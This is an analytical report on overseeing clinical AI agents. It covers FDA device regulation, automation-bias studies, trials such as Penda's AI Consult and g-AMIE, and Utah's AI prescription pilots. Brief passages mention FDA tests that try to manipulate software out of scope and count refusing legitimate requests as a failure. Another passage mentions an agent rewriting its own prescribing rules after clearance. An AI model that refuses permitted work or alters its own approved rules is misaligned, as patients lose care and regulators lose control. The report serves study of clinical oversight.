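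In October 2026, the AMA called on the FDA to adopt risk-based oversight of generative AI that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. In April, it had asked Congress for FDA review when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). Device regulation is compatible with the AMA's wider position because the FDA can control the tool without giving it a doctor's authority.

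### Models without a narrow purpose

Regulating by intended use works best for a product with a single purpose. A general-purpose language model can discuss a rash, a cancer scan and a divorce in the same conversation, regardless of its labelled use. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the UK device regulator (MHRA), warns that AI systems may show capabilities beyond the scope their makers have validated, which raises the risk of unintended use and harm to patients.

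Supporters of device regulation reply that makers would have to test the finished product, not just the general model. The FDA's proposed tests include attempts to push the software out of scope through manipulation or a long conversation, and refusing legitimate requests would also count as a failure. Makers can also limit the model's role. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician. However, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is little practical experience with this approach.

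The UpDoc design is persuasive for narrow tasks. It doesn't help much with the agent that Bergman wants for a rural clinic, which would have to handle whatever problem a patient brought. The FDA could give such an agent a very broad intended use, but then the label wouldn't do much to limit what the agent does.

Enforcement is another difficulty. LaRocco and colleagues note that the FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service, yet Utah's pilot already covered renewals of 192 drugs. Requirements for testing before sale protect patients only if the FDA applies them to products already in use.

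### Agents that change after clearance

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the lawyer James Hennessy warns that an agent the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July. Device law already generally requires a maker to get new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so an agent that rewrote its own prescribing rules could put its maker in breach. But requiring a new application for every improvement, or having a license lapse with every change, would discourage makers from fixing faults.

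The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. It can then make those changes without applying again. A plan for the fluid-ordering program might let the maker retrain it on newer records if the retrained version made no more errors than the old one on a fixed set of cases. Extending the program to children would still need a new application. Covington notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

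Such a plan works for changes the maker can foresee and control. But an agent built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model. The FDA has asked for advice on this problem and on what to do when a maker can't specify future changes. One idea is for model developers to file confidential information with the FDA, including commitments to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, so a device maker might still have to negotiate for notice in its own contract. Innolitics suggests rerunning the original tests every night, which would catch some unannounced changes.

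The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, favors this trade because premarket studies are expensive and test only one version. Innolitics is right that monitoring can reveal failures no earlier study would find, but some patients may have been harmed by then. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, while the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes.

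### Who answers the alert

Device law barely covers how a clinical team divides its work. The FDA can ask the maker for evidence that an agent recognizes an emergency and alerts someone in time, and it can require instructions that name the intended user. But it doesn't decide whether the nurse or the resident must answer the alert, how quickly, or who takes over if the resident is in surgery.

Supporters can reply that hospitals, employers and state boards already make those decisions for other equipment. For example, the FDA regulates heart monitors, but hospitals schedule the staff who respond to the alarms. This comparison is fair for software that alerts people but weaker for an agent that acts alone, because the hospital would have to decide who is responsible for the patient between the agent's actions, and FDA clearance does not determine that.

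In the potassium case, the agent could order the 40 milliequivalents without a doctor's signature only if the FDA had cleared it for that use and both state law and hospital rules allowed it to place orders. If the patient's creatinine had doubled since the previous day, a carefully written intended use statement would exclude the patient, so the agent would have to stop. The hospital would still have to decide which clinician took over.

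## Do clinicians catch the errors of the AI they supervise?

The AMA wants a physician to check AI decisions, and the licensing schemes of Bressman and Bergman rely on clinicians to notice errors while a new system is on trial. These arrangements protect patients only if the reviewers find the errors. In the evidence so far, clinicians catch some errors and miss many, and the share they miss depends heavily on how their work is organized.

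### Alerts that clinicians learned to ignore

Doctors have had computer warnings about their prescriptions for decades, and they often dismiss them. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged about half of the overrides they examined in outpatient prescribing to be appropriate. But people who see mostly irrelevant alerts get used to dismissing them, which is known as alert fatigue, and may then dismiss an important one.

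The sepsis model that Bergman cites is a well-known example. It was made by Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic had reported considerably better accuracy. The company has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

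Clinicians also accept some wrong automated diagnoses. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, describes a study in which automated readings of heart tracings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted a quarter of these errors. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

The difference may arise because doctors do whatever takes the least effort. It is easier to dismiss an alert, which interrupts a decision they have already made, and to accept an automated reading, which arrives as a finished answer. An agent's draft order is much more like the reading, since it also arrives as a finished answer.

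### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

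The researchers gave half of the physicians advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if those cases accounted for the whole difference, scores on them were about 28 points lower.

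Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but not whether training reduces it. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a no-AI baseline. Correct advice helped the participants a great deal, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

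Experience helps somewhat. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
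|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to practice, because no hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. Radiologists might do better in practice, or they might do worse, since those who rarely met an error might be even less alert to one.

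Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI system made by itself. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the AI's answers with cited sources and could revise their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

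When physicians thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Hospitals often ask for citations as a safeguard, but here plausible ones seem to have made errors harder to catch. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove that harm.

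Some experiments seem more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 readings, or about 7 percent. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted a harmful error in 12.

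However, both percentages look low partly because they count mistakes against all readings, including the many in which the AI was right. By that measure the dermatologists look safe too, because 17 is only about 2 percent of their 736 decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should care about the share of all decisions that go wrong, but to find out whether supervision works, it needs the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. That share is harder to measure. In the lung trial, 12 of 120 is 10 percent, but pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong independently of the AI.

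*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of an AI system's responses. It found that cardiologists usually spotted the hallucinations and that cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall. This is encouraging, but a count based on cardiologists' reports leaves out any hallucination they didn't notice.

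### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used AI to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, read the record as the clinician filled it in and returned a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert but could then leave the decision unchanged.

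*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda had split the clinicians at random within each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

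OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in documentation. Even so, a reduction of this size in working clinics is stronger evidence than a better score on written cases.

At first, the clinicians mostly ignored the tool. They left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20 percent, but stayed near 40 percent in the group with hidden alerts. The extra care made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. In one case from the early weeks, an infant with low oxygen died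 after the tool produced several red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports patient outcomes from a later randomized trial in the same network, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimate favored AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's statement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

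An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. This suggests that alerts have become much more relevant, although the figure of one in eight for Epic's sepsis alerts measured something different. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6 percent. Unlike in the earlier study, the clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the weaker result.

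Penda's results are good evidence for using AI to check clinicians' decisions, but weaker evidence for having clinicians supervise an AI agent. If a clinician overlooks a mistake in an agent's order, the mistake reaches the patient, whereas a patient whose clinician ignores a correct alert from AI Consult gets the same care they would have had without the alert.

### When the physician checks the AI

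Google's g-AMIE study came closer to what the AMA has in mind. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the system held text interviews with actors playing patients. A second AI component checked each reply and tried to remove any individualized diagnosis or treatment advice. Afterwards, g-AMIE wrote up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician edited these and decided whether to send the message.

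For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same work under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview. Across 60 scenarios, they sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of cases. The leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of g-AMIE's cases, 63.3 percent of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 53.3 percent of the doctors'. Supervising g-AMIE took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

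Independent physicians judged that the supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They rated the supervisor's final decision as appropriate half the time. The supervisors did reliably correct details that g-AMIE made up. Some of their other edits were for brevity or billing, which a rater judging diagnostic quality wouldn't reward.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human interviewers, who had no training in this way of working and normally give advice as they go. No one could examine a patient, either. But the study gives little support to the idea that physician approval made the system good, because most of the quality was already in the draft.

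### What separates good supervision from poor

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose an AI gets a fraction *e* of its drafts wrong, the reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of those, and the reviewer spoils a fraction *h* of the drafts that were right. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*.

If 5 of 100 drafts are wrong and the reviewer fixes 60 percent of them, review removes 3 errors. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 2 percent of the other 95, review adds 1.9, so the net gain is small. If the AI improves until only 1 draft in 100 is wrong, the same reviewer removes 0.6 errors and adds about 2, so review does more harm than good. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which favors the AI, because a reviewer who stops one tenfold overdose is well worth having even if they needlessly reword twenty messages.

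This may be why human review has added so little in trials with strong models. *AI Consilium* summarizes three randomized trials in which physicians using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. To keep review useful as its agent improves, a hospital should probably have reviewers look for a few dangerous faults instead of redoing the whole case.

Clinicians also need time to catch errors. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review is summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), concluded that people are especially likely to skip checking an automated system when they are under mental load. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure didn't make experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

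Everett, Bunning and colleagues found in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) that clinicians diagnosing written cases took about ten and a half minutes per case if they saw the AI's opinion first. At that pace, reviewing two hundred drafts would take 35 hours. A potassium order needs far less thought than a hard diagnosis, but even at two minutes per order, two hundred would take almost seven hours of a shift. Confidence thresholds, which send only some drafts to a reviewer, could reduce the reviewing time.

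Everett and colleagues tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, so that it couldn't sway them. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent. Those who saw it second scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent before they saw it. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

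One reason may be that the AI was swayed too, because physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system. In a sample of those cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. However, the trial had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about which order is better for catching them. Chanda's physicians committed to an answer first and still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Forming an opinion first also takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

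Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse a draft. In interviews, g-AMIE's supervisors complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. A ward doctor would be in a similar position if they could sign or reject a potassium order but had no time to visit the bedside.

Managers can also discourage doctors from refusing an agent's drafts. Penda's comparisons between colleagues worked because most of its red alerts were right. Ranking a hospital's doctors by how often they accepted an agent's drafts would do harm, because those who refused bad drafts would appear to perform worse. It would be better to measure how often reviewers made the right choice on drafts whose correct answer was already known.

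### Whether supervisors keep their skill

Even a good supervisor may get worse over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such a tool. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards.

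This was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Finding polyps depends on constant visual attention, which may fade faster than the ability to judge a drug dose. The evidence on language models is even weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees may lose diagnostic skill, but it bases this warning largely on opinion pieces and surveys.

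Penda's clinicians seemed to improve. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent over the study, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent among clinicians who couldn't see the signals. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians learning what to write in their notes to avoid a red signal, and the researchers didn't test them with the tool switched off.

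The two results are compatible because AI Consult gave clinicians feedback after they had made a decision, which is how people usually learn, while the colonoscopy tool did part of the looking for them. An agent that drafts every order is closer to the colonoscopy tool, so a hospital that uses one has more reason to worry about its residents than Penda had about its clinical officers.

### A trial that would settle the question

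Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents still use benchmarks, simulations or old records. In a decisive trial, researchers would randomly assign hospital wards to one of three arrangements for a common task such as potassium replacement: clinicians working without the agent, clinicians approving each of its drafts, or the agent acting alone within a strict protocol. The third arrangement would need legal permission and would have to build on earlier, smaller trials with less human review.

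On the wards where clinicians approve drafts, the researchers would also plant an error in perhaps one draft in 200. If a clinician signed one of these drafts, a pharmacist would intercept it before the drug reached the patient. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. The researchers would measure the share of planted errors that clinicians catch, a figure most existing studies lack. Varying the number of drafts per shift would show how quickly that share falls as the workload rises.

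The main outcome would be harmful orders from any source, including correct drafts that a clinician had made worse. The trial would count the planted errors separately. Each group would need about 4,700 orders for a good chance of detecting a fall in harmful orders from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and more than that because orders from the same ward tend to resemble each other. That is feasible for a large health system. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions in primary care would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial should run for at least six months, because clinicians' attention may fade once the agent has been right for weeks. It should also test clinicians without the agent at the start and the end.

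If, at realistic hospital workloads, wards where clinicians approved the agent's orders had clearly fewer harmful orders than wards where the agent acted alone, the case for mandatory review of that task would be strong. If the rates were similar even when clinicians reviewed only 20 drafts a shift, their time would be better spent on patients the protocol excludes, such as one whose creatinine has doubled since the previous day.

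## Trials and pilots of AI acting with less human review

Before letting an agent replace a patient's potassium on its own, even in a trial, a hospital would want to know how AI has performed with less human review. Several trials offer some evidence, and Utah has been testing AI on prescriptions since January 2026. In some of these projects a clinician still sees every patient, while in one kind of eye screening no clinician looks at the images before the patient gets a result.

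### Interviews before the appointment

Most language models tested on real patients have worked alongside a clinician who makes the decisions. In 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported on 100 adults who had typed conversations with AMIE, the system behind g-AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. A human supervisor watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never needed to. A chart review eight weeks later showed that AMIE had listed the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. Blinded raters judged its treatment plans about as safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

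The study had no control group, and every patient went on to see a clinician. The study provides decent evidence that AMIE can interview patients while someone watches, but much weaker evidence that it could treat them.

Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, randomized trial in China with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. The specialists still made every decision. The main results concerned time and communication, so the trial doesn't show whether the shorter consultations were better for patients' health.

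### One radiologist instead of two

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to reduce radiologists' work in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. For half of the trial's roughly 106,000 women, AI software first scored the mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

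Kristina Lång's team at Lund University published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it passed narrowly because the upper limit of the interval was an 18 percent increase.

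Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave about as many false alarms. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the additional cancers were confined to the milk ducts and might never have caused harm. Even so, these results are strong evidence that a screening program can drop the second reader for most mammograms. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results don't show whether a program can drop both readers.

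### Prescribing unless a doctor objects

LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, which Chen and colleagues reported in 2025. The trial's algorithm, daGOAT, analyzed laboratory data and prescribed an immunosuppressant for graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the recipient's body. A physician could veto the prescription.

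A veto requires less of a doctor than a signature does, because an order subject to veto goes ahead even if nobody looks at it, while an unsigned order does not. The number of vetoes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many orders the doctors examined. Utah officials make the same distinction in a draft bill dated November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft counts a clinician's review as "meaningful" only if the clinician evaluates the AI's output for that patient before it takes effect and has the authority to change or reject it, which excludes arrangements where the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.

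Transplant patients also have frequent blood tests and see specialists often, so their doctors have a good chance of noticing a bad prescription quickly. Someone who renews a blood pressure drug from home may not see a clinician for months.

In another design, the clinician sets the rules in advance and the software applies them. Nayak and colleagues (2023) gave half of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that asked for their blood sugar readings and told them how much insulin to take, following a dosing protocol. After eight weeks, 81 percent of the patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25 percent of the others. The trial was far too small to reveal rare overdoses, but the design resembles a standing order and gave the software little room to depart from the protocol.

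### Eye screening without a clinician

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in April 2018, is the oldest and most autonomous of these systems. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year.

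Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The operators had no experience of eye imaging and only four hours' training. Among the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease that called for a referral, and the software detected 173 (87 percent). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the software, but an independent reading center determined which patients had the disease.

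Missing 25 patients out of 198 is more tolerable here than in many other tasks. The disease usually progresses slowly, the patient returns in a year, and a false alarm leads only to a specialist visit. Many patients also don't follow through when referred to an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22 percent of the referral group within six months.

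IDx-DR is used to answer one question about one kind of image, and it does not start treatment. Renewing a prescription is a much broader task, because the reasons to stop a drug can involve almost any part of a patient's health.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The first prescription pilot in Utah's regulatory sandbox is with Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties had signed it by October 24, 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal.

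The patient pays $4, proves their identity, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a national network that tracks what pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about any changes, including side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose, and it must escalate complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

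The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine groups, including pills for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as inhalers, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Despite the last exclusion, the agreement includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally set by blood test, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

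Doctronic may never receive the results of those blood tests, because pharmacy records don't include laboratory data, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. The office acknowledges in the memo that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers, but notes that human clinicians often renew prescriptions with little information too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests without much individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. Requiring full records would also exclude many patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22 percent of Utah adults. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but not require either.

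The comparison with hurried doctors is fair, but it shows only that the AI may be no worse than a rather low standard. Emergency refills by pharmacists are a weaker precedent because they are meant to last until the patient reaches a prescriber, while Doctronic replaces contact with the prescriber.

In the same memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It also wanted Doctronic to ask about bleeding before every renewal of three drugs that reduce clotting, and to have current laboratory results for those patients. Several clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before the launch, and the state had removed the drugs they thought riskiest. The need for further changes four months later suggests the first review wasn't thorough enough.

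### Three phases and no pass marks

Doctors are supposed to do less as the pilot goes on. The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent, and escalated cases every quarter |

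Phase One measures how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase Two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. The agreement sets no passing threshold for any of these measures, including how often physicians must agree with the AI. Without thresholds set beforehand, a state will find it easier to decide that whatever result it gets is good enough.

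Sources also differ on how long Phase One lasts. Under the agreement, it covers 250 patients in total. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, similarly mentions 250 renewals of each drug class. With nine groups, that would mean up to 2,250 renewals, a considerably better test.

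### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In a letter dated April 20, it strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment and warned that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it.

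The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that Doctronic reports to the state every month, and that the state can cancel the pilot if it proves unsafe. They refused mainly because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. They invited the board to help review the pilot's data and future proposals.

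This reply answers anyone who thought the AI was already working alone, but it doesn't adequately answer the board's concern about what comes later. The state can't rely on physician review to justify a plan that ends physician review of most renewals. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar objection in its May *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review would become episodic.

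Utah's own draft bill supports the objection. Nonalgorithmic reports that under the bill, checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they have reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. By that definition, Doctronic would work without meaningful review in Phases Two and Three, and the bill would allow that only in the sandbox.

### Whether a doctor still approves each renewal

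The headline on Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, said in July that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". State documents from the spring contradict this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, places the pilot in Phase One, in which a licensed practitioner authorized every request. The April 21 reply to the board confirms this, and the May 6 memo also describes physicians reviewing every renewal in Phase One. Tanner reported on November 4 that a practitioner still authorized each renewal, so the pilot was almost certainly still in Phase One ten months after it began.

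Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows the AI to renew prescriptions alone in later phases of the pilot. The state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), described the pilot as an evaluation of "autonomous AI".

Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, citing figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. If Phase One covered only 250 patients, the pilot would probably have finished it by now. Either the state is counting patients separately for each group of drugs, or it has chosen to keep Doctronic in Phase One for longer. The agreement's first twelve months ended in October, so the pilot presumably continues under the single extension of up to a year that the agreement permits.

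### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health, a company that treats acne, issue initial prescriptions as well as renewals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the day the service opens and covers only the activities in Nolla's proposal.

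Doctors must still review every case in which AI writes an acne prescription, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Headlines again gave the impression that doctors were not involved. The title of Vohnoutka (2026), *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, is accurate if "visit" means an appointment.

Utah approved two other pilots at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The University of Utah and Intermountain health systems are among the organizations that signed contracts (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). All three new pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*,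 2026). A separate pilot with Legion Health covers renewals of mental health drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies it by citing a shortage that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care.

A first prescription requires more of the AI than a renewal, even for acne, which is a fairly safe condition to start with. With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. Nolla's system has to distinguish acne from similar conditions and choose a treatment. Some acne drugs can harm a fetus, so it also has to find out whether the patient is or could become pregnant.

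Clinicians also distinguish between renewals and new prescriptions. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers recruited through email lists. Of these, 23.5 percent supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without sign-off for patients without complex conditions. No more than about 5 percent supported letting it write new prescriptions without sign-off, even for low-risk drugs. This suggests that Utah will find the acne pilot harder to defend to the profession than renewals, though the opposition doesn't prove that the AI is unsafe, and prescribers have an interest in keeping the work.

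### Why agreement with doctors is a weak measure

Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time and there have been no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. If the 97 percent refers to the renewals the AI completed, doctors disagreed with at most about 18 of them. Doctronic gave analyses of earlier disagreements to the state of Utah, whose Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

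Software that approves every request can still have a high agreement rate with doctors if most requests should be approved. If 97 of every 100 patients should get their renewal, the software would agree with a perfect doctor 97 percent of the time but miss all three patients who needed a change. A useful report would therefore give the agreement rate separately for patients whom the doctor would have refused. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires separate monthly agreement rates for approvals and denials, so the state should already have this information.

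Doctors make mistakes, and their judgments may not be independent of the AI's. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept it out of automation bias. If the doctor sees only the pharmacy record and conversation that the AI saw, both lack the same facts. For example, if a patient's kidneys are failing and neither has the creatinine result, both will approve the renewal, and their agreement will count as a success in the statistics.

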